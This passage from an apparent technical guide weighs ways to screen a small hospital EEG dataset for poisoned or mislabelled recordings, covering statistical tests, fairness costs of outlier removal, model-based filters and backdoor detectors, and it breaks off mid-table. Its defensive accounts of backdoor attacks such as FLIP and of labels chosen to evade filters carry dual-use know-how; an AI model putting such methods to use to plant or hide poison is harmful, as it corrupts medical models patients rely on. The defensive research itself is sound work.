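All the p-values depend on the same reference recordings, so their errors tend to be correlated. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved that false discovery control holds despite this dependence, but only on average over possible reference sets, and the hospital has just one. A rule that flags any recording scoring above all 80 reference recordings flags 1.2% of honest recordings on average, but more than 3.7% for one reference set in 20. Bates and colleagues also offer a version that protects against an unlucky reference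 set, but it has a higher minimum p-value, as Hennhöfer and Preisach note.

Poisoned recordings in the reference set do more damage, because they can mask other poisoned recordings in the calibration step too. If three of the 80 are poisoned and score very high, a poisoned recording that scores just below them has a p-value of 4/81, or 4.9%, instead of 1.2%.

Reusing recordings can enlarge a small reference set. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes cross-conformal methods, which divide the honest recordings into groups, fit the filter on all but one group, score that group, and repeat. This uses every honest recording for both fitting and reference, but makes the guarantee approximate. Going from 80 reference scores to 100 or 150 also still falls far short of 2,400. With n reference scores, any p-value below 1/(n + 1) requires an assumption about how honest scores are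 distributed above the highest one observed.

### What a small test can prove

The 80% sensitivity is so far an assumption. To measure it, the hospital could plant six poisoned recordings and count how many the filter finds. If it finds four, the estimated detection rate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 96%. A filter that catches 22% of poisoned recordings would find four or more of the six in one test out of 40, and a filter that catches 96% would find four or fewer equally rarely. Finding all six would still be compatible with a true rate of 54%.

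Estimating a detection rate near 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 independent poisoned recordings. Planting them all at once would change the problem, since they would make up almost a third of the data. The hospital could plant six at a time over ten rounds, but every round would reuse the same 20 patients, so the estimate would be much less reliable for other datasets than for this one.

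The team would also have to spread the planted recordings across patients, because six altered recordings of one person may all be caught or all be missed. The test would then be little more than a single trial.

### Scoring recordings or scoring patients

Recordings from the same patient look alike, so their suspicion scores are correlated. If half the variation in honest scores is between patients, 200 recordings from 20 people estimate the average score only as precisely as 36 independent recordings would. In *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, Aggul (2026) found the same problem when estimating accuracy on recordings of 121 children, half of them with ADHD, cut into 15,014 two-second windows. The best model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cases and on controls) was 73%. The 95% interval ran from 66% to 80%, a width determined by the number of children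 rather than the number of windows.

The team can compare each recording with all the others, each patient's average with other patients' averages, or each recording with the other nine from the same patient. The best choice depends on how the attacker distributes the poison. In the table, half the variation in scores is between patients, and poisoning raises a recording's score by three standard deviations. Each entry is the resulting shift divided by the normal spread for that comparison, treating that spread as known.

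| Comparison | One of a patient's ten recordings poisoned | All ten poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Recording against all recordings | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Patient's average against other patients | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Recording against the same patient's other nine | 4.0 | 0 |

Averaging a patient's recordings nearly hides a single altered one. Comparing the recordings only with each other misses a patient whose recordings are all altered in the same way. Using both methods covers both cases but requires more tests and produces more false alarms. If a patient-level flag leads to the removal of an honest patient, the study loses ten recordings and 5% of its participants.

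Treating recordings from the same patient as independent makes p-values too small. Suppose the 80 reference recordings come from eight patients, and each patient's recordings score almost identically. An honest ninth patient has a one in nine chance of being the strangest of the nine. When that happens, all ten of their recordings can have p-values of 1.2%, and the team sees ten apparently strong findings that come from one ordinary coincidence.

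*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) restores the guarantee by treating patients, not recordings, as interchangeable. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) give each of K reference groups, here patients, a weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its records. The remaining 1/(K + 1) stands for the new group. They use these weights for prediction intervals, but the same weights also give a p-value for a new patient's recording. That p-value cannot be below 1/(K + 1). With eight reference patients the minimum is 11%, so the hospital could not flag anyone at the 5% level. Screening 12 patients at that level with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 239 reference patients.

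Putting five of each patient's recordings in the reference set and testing the other five gives a lower false-alarm rate than the filter will have on new patients, because an honest patient with strange recordings has equally strange ones in the reference set. It also makes poisoned patients harder to detect, since their five altered reference recordings make the other five look normal. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) explains that a new observation on an existing subject isn't interchangeable with the pooled data, and that one valid option is to use that subject's data alone. For a patient with nine other recordings, the smallest possible p-value is then 10%.

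Aggul measured this effect for diagnosis, though nobody seems to have measured it for poisoning filters. When windows from the same person could fall on both sides of the split, a random forest reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6% for ADHD and 92.0% for Parkinson's disease. When he kept each person's windows on one side, it fell to 61.0% and 56.2%, where guessing would give 50%. His windows overlapped in time, so the inflation is probably larger than it would be for ten separate recordings. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* reports that only 17 of 63 studies that used deep learning to identify a clinical disorder had clearly avoided putting the same person's data on both sides of the split.

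### Which patients a filter removes

Poisoning filters wrongly flag some kinds of patients more often than others. Most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary data cleaning, which often uses the same rules, such as removing values several standard deviations from the mean.

Patients with rare diseases are the clearest case of honest records being removed. Shyr, Tinker and colleagues (2026), in *An EHR-based framework for modeling growth curves and constructing growth centile charts*, cleaned the height records of 452,470 young patients, partly by excluding measurements more than four standard deviations from a fitted growth curve. When they checked the exclusions by hand, they found that the cleaning had removed two patients with Marfan syndrome, which makes people unusually tall, and one with Prader-Willi syndrome, which stunts growth. They put all three back, who were a much larger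 share of the study's 99 patients with Marfan syndrome and 67 with Prader-Willi than of the whole dataset.

Stricter rules can remove the very patients a study is about. In *Effect of nutrition survey ‘cleaning criteria’ on estimates of malnutrition prevalence*, Crowe, Seal and colleagues (2014) applied five standard cleaning rules to surveys of 163,228 children in 21 countries. The strictest rule excluded three to five times as many records as the loosest, and cut the estimated number of severely malnourished children India should plan to treat from 8.7 million to 6.5 million. In nine countries it excluded every potential case. The rule removes children more than three standard deviations from the survey's own average, and severe wasting means being more than three standard deviations below the international standard, so the rule removes every severe case wherever the average child meets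 that standard.

Some of those extreme values were surely errors, and keeping them does harm too. *The Effect of Random Error on Diagnostic Accuracy* gives the example of 900 children, nine of them severely malnourished. Nine measurement errors in the same range would double the reported prevalence. The cut-off matters less in some data. In *Identifying biologically implausible values in big longitudinal data*, a study of Brazilian growth records, tightening one cut-off from six standard deviations to three lowered the prevalence of severe stunting in girls only from 3.52% to 3.04%.

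Quality checks on brain scans remove some social groups more than others. *Balancing Data Quality and Bias* (Peverill, Russell and colleagues, 2025) examined eight sets of exclusion rules in a US study of 11,836 children. The odds of exclusion for Black children were 1.7 to 2.1 times those for White children, and children from the poorest households had similarly high odds. One recommended rule excluded 28% of non-White children with high scores for psychiatric symptoms, compared with 18.5% of all other children. Most of the racial differences disappeared once the analysis accounted for where each child was scanned, which suggests that the sites that lost more scans also recruited more minority children. A difference between sites calls for a different remedy, but a model trained on the remaining scans would still be trained on fewer minority children.

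According to *Fostering inclusion in EEG measures of pediatric brain activity*, scalp braids make an EEG recording much more likely to exceed rejection thresholds, and studies seldom break down their data loss by race. Better recording methods can help, as *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups* reports, but a hospital screening existing recordings can't change how technicians fitted the electrodes.

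The effect of these removals on the finished model is less clear. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, trained 26,400 models on five datasets, including one of 70,000 heart patients. They flagged outliers by three common rules and replaced the outlying values with the column's mean, median or most common value. One fairness measure was the gap between privileged and disadvantaged groups in how often the model correctly identified positive cases. Cleaning outliers widened this gap in 48.7% of configurations and narrowed it in 3.7%. It also lowered accuracy in 47.6%. The gap in precision, a second fairness measure, widened in 23.8% and narrowed in 14.8%.

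That is more a warning about careless outlier removal than proof that filters disproportionately flag minorities. Guha and colleagues did not find that flagged records generally came from disadvantaged groups, they never deleted a record for being an outlier, and their datasets were far larger than 200 recordings. Cleaning worsened fairness in 50% of cases when they flagged values far outside the middle half of the data, but in 25% when they flagged values more than three standard deviations from the mean. *Picket* (2020) tested another filter and found that it treated majority and minority groups almost equally for most attributes in two demographic datasets.

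A team can't protect minority groups just by declining to screen, because leaving bad labels in place can hurt them as well. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), the same rate of label errors changed calibration error (the mismatch between predicted and actual probabilities) 1.5 times as much for minority groups as for majority groups.

### Alternatives to deletion

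Deleting all 24 flagged recordings is the simplest response, but the team could also give them less weight in training, change their labels, or have someone review them. The table shows the average outcome in the running example if all six poisoned recordings have flipped labels. The last row is based on a hypothetical neurologist who recognises three-quarters of the flagged poisoned recordings and wrongly rejects one honest recording in 20.

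| Response to the flagged recordings | Poison left in training | Cost to honest recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1.2 recordings | 19.4 lost |
| Halve their weight | equivalent of 3.6 | equivalent of 9.7 lost |
| Switch their labels | 1.2 recordings | 19.4 mislabelled |
| Review, then delete those rejected | 2.4 recordings | 1.0 lost |

Halving the weight of flagged recordings keeps rare patients in the data but also keeps half the influence of the poison. It makes most sense when the flagged recordings are mostly honest and a few poisoned ones would do limited harm. It offers less protection against a backdoor, which may need only a few examples.

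Switching labels is the worst choice here, because it corrects about five labels and makes 19 correct ones wrong. With two classes, it reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half the flagged labels are wrong. Relabelling can work well when a filter is that precise. When Guha and colleagues switched labels that an automatic method had flagged, accuracy improved in 61.9% of configurations, and the gap in correctly identified positive cases narrowed in 81%, but the gap in precision widened more often than it narrowed. Relabelling also doesn't help against clean-label poisoning, because the poisoned records already have correct labels.

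Review loses the fewest honest patients, and one neurologist can manage 24 recordings. Larger studies confirm that review saves a lot of data. In *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging in the German National Cohort (NAKO)*, statistical limits flagged 5,082 participants, or 17%, and reviewers accepted between 35% and 45% of those in each outlier category. Review doesn't always change a study's conclusions, though. *The impact of quality control on cortical morphometry comparisons in autism* found very similar differences between autistic and non-autistic people with manual and automated quality ratings.

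Those reviewers were looking for bad scans, which is easier than looking for poison. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Data Poisoning Detection* warns that it is hard to tell whether a record is poisoned or merely unusual. If a flagged recording looks normal to the neurologist, the team could compare the file with the original on the EEG machine or ask the clinic to record the patient again.

The team can list the removed records by patient, diagnosis, site and demographic group, and train the model with and without them. Crowe and colleagues similarly want nutrition surveys to report their cleaning rules. Peverill and colleagues recommend treating excluded participants as missing data, for example with multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values and carries the uncertainty into the result. This approach suits a statistical estimate better than a classifier trained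 on raw EEG, and it can't recover a rare patient's data if no similar patients remain in the dataset.

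## Filters that train a provisional model to find harmful or mislabelled records

Flipping a label doesn't change the recording's measurements, so distance-based filters can easily miss it. A team that trains a provisional model can also check whether the model's prediction contradicts a record's label and whether the model improves when trained without that record. Böttinger (2021) argues for a model-based approach because clustering and anomaly detection often work poorly in high dimensions and depend on arbitrary thresholds. But the filter can't be much better than its model, and a model trained on 200 recordings from 20 patients is usually weak.

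### Records the model fits badly

The simplest method is to train a model on all the records and remove those with the highest loss. For a classifier, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the record's label. If a recording is labelled "no seizure", the loss is 0.1 when the model gives that label a 90% probability and 2.3 when it gives it 10%. The team can then retrain on the remaining records and repeat, because a model trained on fewer wrong labels should fit the remaining wrong ones less well.

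The model has already learned from the labels the team wants to check, which makes wrong labels harder to detect. For ordinary linear regression, we can calculate the size of this effect. If the model would make an error of e on a record left out of training, its error after training on that record is (1 − h)e. The leverage, h, lies between 0 and 1 and averages (p + 1)/n for n records with p features. With 200 records and five features, the average is 3%, so nearly all of the error remains. With 95 features, it is 48%, so almost half of the error disappears. With 199 features, the model usually fits every record exactly, so the losses are all zero, whatever the labels. Records with unusual measurements have the highest leverage, so wrong labels on them are especially hard to detect.

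Cross-validation avoids this problem. The team could divide the 20 patients into five groups of four, train on four groups, predict the labels of the fifth, and repeat until every recording has an out-of-fold prediction, meaning one from a model that wasn't trained on that recording. Each patient's recordings have to stay in one group, because otherwise the model could learn a flipped label from some of them and predict it for the others.

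### Labels the model contradicts

Suppose six of the 200 EEG recordings have flipped labels, and the team flags every recording whose label differs from the model's out-of-fold prediction. If the model is 65% accurate, this filter wrongly flags 35% of the correctly labelled recordings, or 68 of 194. It flags a mislabelled recording whenever the model predicts the true label, so it catches about four of the six.

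| Accuracy of the provisional model | Flipped labels flagged, of 6 | Honest labels flagged, of 194 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3.9 | 68 | 5% |
| 80% | 4.8 | 39 | 11% |
| 95% | 5.7 | 10 | 37% |

When the provisional model is 65% accurate, poisoned recordings make up only a slightly larger share of the flagged list than of the full dataset, where they make up 3%. Accuracy that low is not unusual for EEG. Aggul's random forest reached 61% for ADHD when each child's windows were all kept in either the training set or the test set.

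Confident learning, a standard method for finding label errors, demands stronger evidence before it flags a record:

1. Calculate out-of-fold probabilities for every record.
2. For each label, average the model's probability for that label over the records that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Flag a record if its probability for a different label reaches that label's threshold.
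4. Remove the flagged records and train the final model on the rest.

If recordings labelled "seizure" have an average predicted seizure probability of 70%, the filter uses 70% as the threshold for that label. It keeps a recording labelled "no seizure" with a seizure probability of 60%, although simple disagreement between label and prediction would have flagged it, and removes one with a probability of 75%. These thresholds also adjust for a model that is consistently overconfident about one label. They can't compensate for a model that barely separates the labels, because the average probabilities are then close to 50% and many correctly labelled records exceed them.

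Nearest-neighbour relabelling uses a very simple provisional model. An open textbook from eCampusOntario describes a 2018 version by Paudice and colleagues. For each record, the filter finds the k nearest neighbours and their most common label. If the share of neighbours with that label exceeds a set threshold, the filter assigns that label to the record.

Relabelling records by their nearest neighbours worked well on wearable-sensor data used to recognise what a person was doing. In *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (2022), flipping 15% of the labels cut a small neural network's accuracy from 94% to 39%, and relabelling with nine neighbours brought it back to 91%. The defence used a trusted dataset, and its nearest-neighbour model predicted labels on this task with more than 90% accuracy, which few EEG tasks would allow.

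Relabelling could seriously damage the hospital's data. If a patient has one seizure recording and nine labelled "no seizure", the nearest neighbours of the seizure recording may well be the other nine, because they come from the same person. The filter would then relabel the patient's only seizure recording as "no seizure". Taking neighbours only from other patients avoids this, but the filter then depends on how similar different people's seizures look.

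These methods all look for wrong labels, so they may miss clean-label poisoning. An attacker who can alter measurements can also design records to have a low loss.

### Records whose removal improves the model

Nelson and colleagues' "reject on negative impact" (RONI) filter trains a model with and without each record, and rejects the record if including it lowers accuracy on a validation set by more than a chosen amount. It can detect bad measurements as well as bad labels, but not a backdoor or targeted attack that leaves validation accuracy unchanged.

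In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) say RONI had some success with spam because an attacker can do noticeable harm with a single email containing every word in the dictionary. They consider the method unsuitable where each record has only a small effect.

A small validation set makes the effect of a single poisoned record almost impossible to see. Suppose a hospital has 40 validation recordings, and each of six poisoned recordings lowers the model's true accuracy by half a point. Measured accuracy moves in steps of 2.5 points, so a half-point change usually won't show up. Retraining also changes a few predictions by chance. Leaving out a clean recording might correct 0.5% of predictions and spoil another 0.5%, while leaving out a poisoned one might correct 1% and spoil 0.5%.

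Under these assumptions, measured accuracy rises 28% of the time when the team leaves out a poisoned recording and 15% of the time when it leaves out an honest one. Removing every recording whose absence raises accuracy would discard about 30 honest recordings and fewer than two of the six poisoned ones. Removing only those whose absence raises accuracy by at least five points would discard about three honest recordings and usually no poisoned ones. The team would need roughly 1,600 independent validation recordings for the half-point effect to stand two standard errors above chance variation, but the hospital has 40, from four patients.

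Leaving out one patient at a time instead of one recording makes the effect larger and takes 20 tests instead of 200. If all ten of a patient's recordings are poisoned and their effects add up, leaving that patient out could raise accuracy by five points, or two more correct validation recordings. However, leaving out a patient whose recordings are clean also changes the model more, so the chance variation grows too.

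#### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a record without retraining. The approximate change in validation loss is

(1/n) gᵥᵀH⁻¹gᵢ,

where n is the number of training records, gᵢ is the gradient of record i's loss (how strongly, and in which direction, the record pulls on the model's parameters), and gᵥ is the gradient of the average validation loss. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which determine how far the parameters move when one pull disappears. A negative result means that removal should lower the validation loss, so the record looks harmful.

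Loss changes smoothly, so this score doesn't move in 2.5-point steps, but it still depends on the same 40 recordings. If none of the four validation patients has a rare form of epilepsy, the recordings of a training patient who does have it may look useless or harmful, even if they would be valuable for future patients. Influence functions are attractive mainly because they save time on large models. A team that fits logistic regression to 200 recordings can retrain the model 200 times instead, leaving out a different recording each time.

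#### Data Shapley values

Removing one record at a time can also miss similar poisoned records, because those that remain can cause the same damage. Suppose two identical poisoned recordings lower accuracy from 80% to 70%, and either one alone would lower it just as much. Removing just one leaves accuracy at 70%, so each appears harmless.

The data Shapley value, adapted from game theory, deals with this by considering every order in which the team could add records to the training set. A record's value is the average change in validation accuracy when it is added, across all those orders. In the example, whichever poisoned recording is added first lowers accuracy by ten points, and adding its twin later has no further effect. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of −5 points and looks suspicious.

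There are far too many orders of 200 records to try them all, so software samples some of them. A thousand orders with a refit after each record would take 200,000 fits, which is practical for a simple classifier on a small dataset but not for a large neural network. Sampling more orders makes the average more exact for the given validation set, but even a million orders would not correct the error if the four validation patients are unrepresentative.

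### Tracking accuracy in health data

An early defence for medical data tracks several measures of the model's overall accuracy and looks for deviations, instead of testing every record. Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, along with an attack that generates harmful records for many kinds of model. They tested the attack with six algorithms on five health care datasets. An attacker could aim for a particular wrong diagnosis or for errors in general. The attack needed only summary statistics of the training data, and sometimes worked without them, though less effectively. The defence suits a model that a hospital retrains as data arrive, but a study that trains only once has no earlier result to compare with.

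The effect of poisoning is also harder to notice with a small test set. *Data Poisoning Attacks on EEG Signal-based Risk Assessment Systems* (2023) used 1,550 EEG samples in four risk categories and kept 20% for testing. Flipping 5% of the training labels reduced the accuracy of AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, from 99.68% to 96.77%. That is ten mistakes instead of one on 310 test samples, but the same drop on 40 test recordings would be only about one extra mistake. Flipping 25% of the labels reduced accuracy to 73.87%, which would be noticeable even in a small study.

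Accuracy may barely change if strokes or seizures are rare in the data. *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems* (Imam, 2024) used records of 5,110 patients, about 250 of whom had had a stroke. Its attack flipped 25 labels, a tenth of the number of stroke cases, so that two-year-olds were labelled as stroke patients.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of strokes found before | Share of strokes found after |
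|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 88% | 88% | 24% | 27% |
| Logistic regression | 72% | 72% | 60% | 52% |
| Support vector machine | 76% | 74% | 43% | 47% |

These figures are weaker evidence about the attack than they seem. The number of stroke cases in the test set rose from 173 to 190, so about 17 of the flipped labels apparently ended up there and only about eight in the training data. Part of the "after" score therefore measures agreement with wrong labels. A hospital that sets aside test data from an already poisoned dataset would have the same problem.

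The attack also changed the estimated importance of features in the random forest. Age stayed first, but blood glucose, gender or type of work replaced body mass index in second place, depending on the tool. Imam suggests that such sudden changes could be a sign of an attack, but did not test a filter based on them or measure how much the rankings vary between clean training runs. Here, a table of diagnoses by age would have revealed the toddlers recorded as having strokes.

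### Trimmed regression and drug doses

When a model predicts a number instead of a category, an attacker can choose extreme values and do more damage with each record. Jagielski and colleagues studied this with warfarin, a blood thinner whose safe dose varies greatly between patients. They sampled 1,400 records from a dataset of 5,700 patients and split them equally into training, validation and test sets. Their strongest attack adjusted both the measurements and the doses of invented patients to make the model's errors as large as possible. For a regression method called LASSO, the median change in predicted dose was 75% with 8% of the training data poisoned, and rose to 139% with 20% poisoned.

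Their defence, TRIM, repeats the high-loss filter until its choice of records settles down. If a training set contains n honest records and p poisoned ones, TRIM works as follows:

1. Choose n of the n + p records at random and fit a regression.
2. Calculate the error on every record, and keep the n records with the smallest errors.
3. Fit the regression again on those n records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

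The filter can restore dropped records later if a better model fits them well. The minimum covariance determinant uses nearly the same procedure, with distances instead of prediction errors.

Jagielski and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that poisoned records can do to regression without a penalty term. If a filter finds the n records and model with the lowest total squared error, that total can't exceed the total for the n honest records with their own best model, because that was one of the available choices. At most p of the chosen records are poisoned, so at least n − p are honest. The model's average squared error on those honest records is therefore at most n/(n − p) times the average error of a model trained on clean data. With one poisoned record for every five honest ones, the factor is 1.25.

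The proof holds however the attacker made the poison, but it assumes that the algorithm finds the best choice, and TRIM can get stuck at a worse one. The guarantee also covers only n − p honest records. With 190 honest recordings and ten poisoned ones, the factor is only 1.06, but the guarantee leaves out ten honest recordings, which could be all the hospital has from one unusual patient.

In practice TRIM did better than its guarantee, and in most experiments its error was within 1% of the clean model's. Huber regression and RANSAC, two established methods for handling outliers, were unreliable, as was RONI. On house prices, Huber regression more than tripled the error compared with using no defence. However, TRIM used the true number of poisoned records, which no hospital would know.

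In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) measured how much a wrong guess of the poisoning rate affects TRIM. They poisoned three datasets, including the warfarin data, at a rate of 4%, and gave TRIM guesses between 0% and 10%. The error rose when the guess was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed useful honest records. They report that their improved version, iTrim, which searches for the best guess, consistently beat the original in tests on 26 datasets.

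They also found that much less poison could harm warfarin predictions. The attack took real patients' measurements from a similar dataset and replaced each dose with the opposite extreme of the permitted range. Poison amounting to 2% of the data, about as much as one of the dataset's 59 contributors supplied on average, raised the typical model's error by roughly 30% and cut the share of patients with an acceptable predicted dose by 21%. Huber regression was almost unaffected, although it had failed against the attack by Jagielski and colleagues, so a defence that works against one attack with a given amount of poison may fail against another.

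Trimming also requires poisoned records to have large errors. Müller and colleagues point out that a nonlinear model can fit poisoned records placed far from the real data while still fitting the rest. Those records then have small errors, so trimming leaves them in. Such poison does less harm to ordinary predictions, but the same flexibility allows a model to learn a backdoor and keep good accuracy.

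In SEVER (2019), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues apply their variance filter to gradients instead of measurements. SEVER fits a model, removes the records that pull its parameters hardest in the direction where the gradients vary most, and refits. A group of poisoned records that all push the model the same way can stand out even if the model's error on each one is ordinary.

On a drug-design dataset with 10% of the data corrupted, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for other defences and 1.23 on clean data. This was a modest gain over the best alternative, and the dataset had thousands of records. Gradients have as many dimensions as the model has parameters, so a hospital with 95 features and 200 recordings would have too few records for SEVER, as it would for the original variance filter.

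### Retraining against ranking

Most of these studies are several years old and tested only a few filters each. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) compares label filters more carefully, by changing one part of the filter at a time and retraining the model on the records it keeps. The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and an attack called FLIP that plants a backdoor by changing only the labels. FLIP first trains models on images that contain a trigger. It then searches for label changes on the untouched images that would make a new model's training follow the same course. Flipping 3% of the labels made the finished model classify 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer.

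#### Where the filter compares records

A simple filter scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label. Dey and Islam measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned record scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. In an attack that made the model mistake dogs for cats, the filter's AUROC was 0.546 in the feature space of a model trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 in that of DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels. To check whether training with labels was itself the problem, they also trained the first type of model on clean labels. AUROC rose to 0.995, which showed that the poisoned labels had distorted the distances the filter relied on.

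Removing images with a high loss also discarded many clean images, for the same reason. Catching 90% of the flipped labels meant deleting 14,382 clean images in the truck attack and 29,393 (about 60% of all the clean images) in the dog attack. A filter that compared each image with class averages in DINOv2's feature space caught the same share while deleting only 69 clean images in the truck attack and 2,082 in the dog attack.

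This finding gives the hospital a reason to calculate its features without using the labels. Signal strength in five frequency bands already meets that condition. Recordings with the same label may or may not lie close together in those features.

#### Why a better score can leave a worse model

Dey and Islam then let several filters each delete the same number of images, all in DINOv2's feature space, and retrained the model. These are the results for the dog attack, which succeeded 94.7% of the time with no filter:

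| Filter | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neighbours with another label | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Similarity to neighbours with each label | 0.971 | 56.9% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Distance to class averages | 0.951 | 23.0% |
| Distance to trimmed class averages | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The filters with the lowest AUROC produced the safest models. AUROC depends on the order of all 50,000 images, but each filter deleted only the top 2,728, and the class-average filters ranked more of the poisoned images in that group. Confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the trimmed class averages, but the attack success rate after filtering was more than twice as high. Repeated runs with trimmed averages typically varied by about 2.5 points, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, but the gap between confident learning and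 the class averages is far too large for that.

Catching more poison didn't always measurably reduce attack success. When the attacker chose labels to evade the class-average filter, one filter caught 45.0% of the flipped labels and another caught 28.4%, but attack success differed by only about two points, too little to distinguish in three runs. In the dog attack, the same evasion cut the class-average filter's detection rate to 1.4%, while the simple neighbour count still caught 58.5% of the flipped labels.

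#### How much carries over to 200 recordings

The main lesson, to judge a filter by the retrained model, applies to datasets of any size, but the filters may rank differently on small ones. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images from which to estimate an average, whereas the hospital has 100 recordings per label from perhaps ten patients. Twenty neighbours are a tiny part of a CIFAR-10 class but could be all the recordings from two of the hospital's patients. Flipping 3% of the labels would mean six flips in the hospital's data, compared with 1,500 in the experiment, and nobody has established that six flips could plant a backdoor in an EEG classifier.

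The public image model is another obstacle. A nearest-neighbour classifier using DINOv2's features labels CIFAR-10 photographs with 96.3% accuracy, probably because DINOv2 learned from many similar pictures. Dey and Islam warn that medical scans of the same class may not sit close together in that feature space, but they didn't test this. An EEG team would need a model that separates its classes nearly as well without having been trained on its labels. If the model were right 65% of the time, the filter would flag 68 honest recordings, as in the top row of the first table.

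Dey and Islam knew the trigger and tested it on 1,000 images. The hospital wouldn't know an attacker's trigger, so it can't use retraining to find out whether its own data are safe. It can still test each filter by planting its own trigger and some flipped labels, running the filter, retraining, and counting how often the trigger still works. If it holds out four patients with 20 seizure recordings between them, it can measure attack success only in steps of five percentage points. Rotating the held-out patients until each has been tested would include all 100 seizure recordings. With a simple classifier this takes minutes, although the result still depends on only 20 people.

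## Filters that look inside a neural network

A faint trigger, such as a short pulse added to an EEG recording, may barely change the features that the previous filters compare. A neural network trained on the poisoned recordings can make the trigger easier to find. The network converts each recording, layer by layer, into internal numbers called activations, and those in the last few layers mostly contain what matters for the predicted label. If the network has learned to use the pulse, the pulse changes those activations a great deal.

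### Why poison can separate in the activations

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) explain in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that, after a successful backdoor attack, a network gives poisoned and clean records with the same label the same prediction for different reasons. In a clean "no seizure" recording, the network detects the features of normal brain activity. In a seizure recording with a pulse and a false "no seizure" label, it still detects the features of a seizure, but its response to the pulse overrides them.

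They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10% of the data poisoned. Grouping the images by their activations distinguished poisoned images from honest ones with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for grouping them by their pixels. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) also found that their filter failed on raw images but worked on activations. Training strengthens any signal that predicts the label, and a trigger predicts it almost perfectly.

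Poisoned and clean records produce different activations only if the network has learned the trigger. In *TrojanTime* (2025), a study of attacks on time series, the activations differed clearly only in models where the attack had worked. The difference appeared mainly in the later layers.

### Four methods

#### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues split each class in two and look for poison in one of the halves:

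1. Train a network on all the records and save each record's activations in the last hidden layer.
2. Take one label at a time and reduce its activations to about ten dimensions.
3. Split the records into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres so that the total squared distance from each record to its nearest centre is as small as possible.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

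The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even if the class is clean. The simplest check flags a cluster as suspicious if it makes up less of the class than an attacker could plausibly have poisoned. Another is the silhouette score, which is high when records are much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. The most reliable check in their tests was to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and then use it to classify the removed records. If it gives them another label more often than their own, the cluster is probably poisoned.

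#### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues also take one label at a time, but give each record a suspicion score:

s = ((a − m)·v)²

Here a is the record's list of activations, m is the average list for records with the same label, and v is the top singular direction, along which the activations vary most. The filter removes the highest-scoring records, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned records expected. The team then retrains the network from scratch.

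The paper proves that this filter separates nearly all the poisoned records from the honest ones if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below half, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The guarantee therefore requires a larger distance when the poisoned share is smaller.

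#### SPECTRE

The top singular direction may have nothing to do with the poison if honest records vary more in some other direction. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, correct for this by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that honest records vary equally in every direction. Their filter first reduces the activations to k dimensions. It then makes a robust estimate of the honest records' mean and covariance, uses it to whiten all the records, and scores each one by

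s = hᵀQh / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)).

Here h is a record's whitened activations, Σ is the covariance of all the whitened records, I is the identity matrix, and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. With α = 0 every direction counts equally, and with a very large α only the direction with the largest variance counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 as a compromise.

The covariance estimate has to be robust to poisoned records. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out that ordinary whitening, which includes those records in the covariance, gives every direction the same variance, so the top direction is arbitrary. In one experiment with 125 poisoned images, the filter found none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening.

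#### Deep k-NN

The filter in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) compares labels instead of looking for an unusual group. It resembles nearest-neighbour relabelling, but it finds a record's k nearest neighbours in the network's activations, and it removes the record instead of relabelling it if its label differs from their most common label. It targets feature collision and similar attacks, which place a poisoned record among records with another label. If k is more than twice the number of poisoned records, poisoned records can't make up the majority of any record's neighbours.

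| Method | Assumption about the number of poisoned records | Assumption about their position |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | A minority of the class | One group, more distinct than any honest group |
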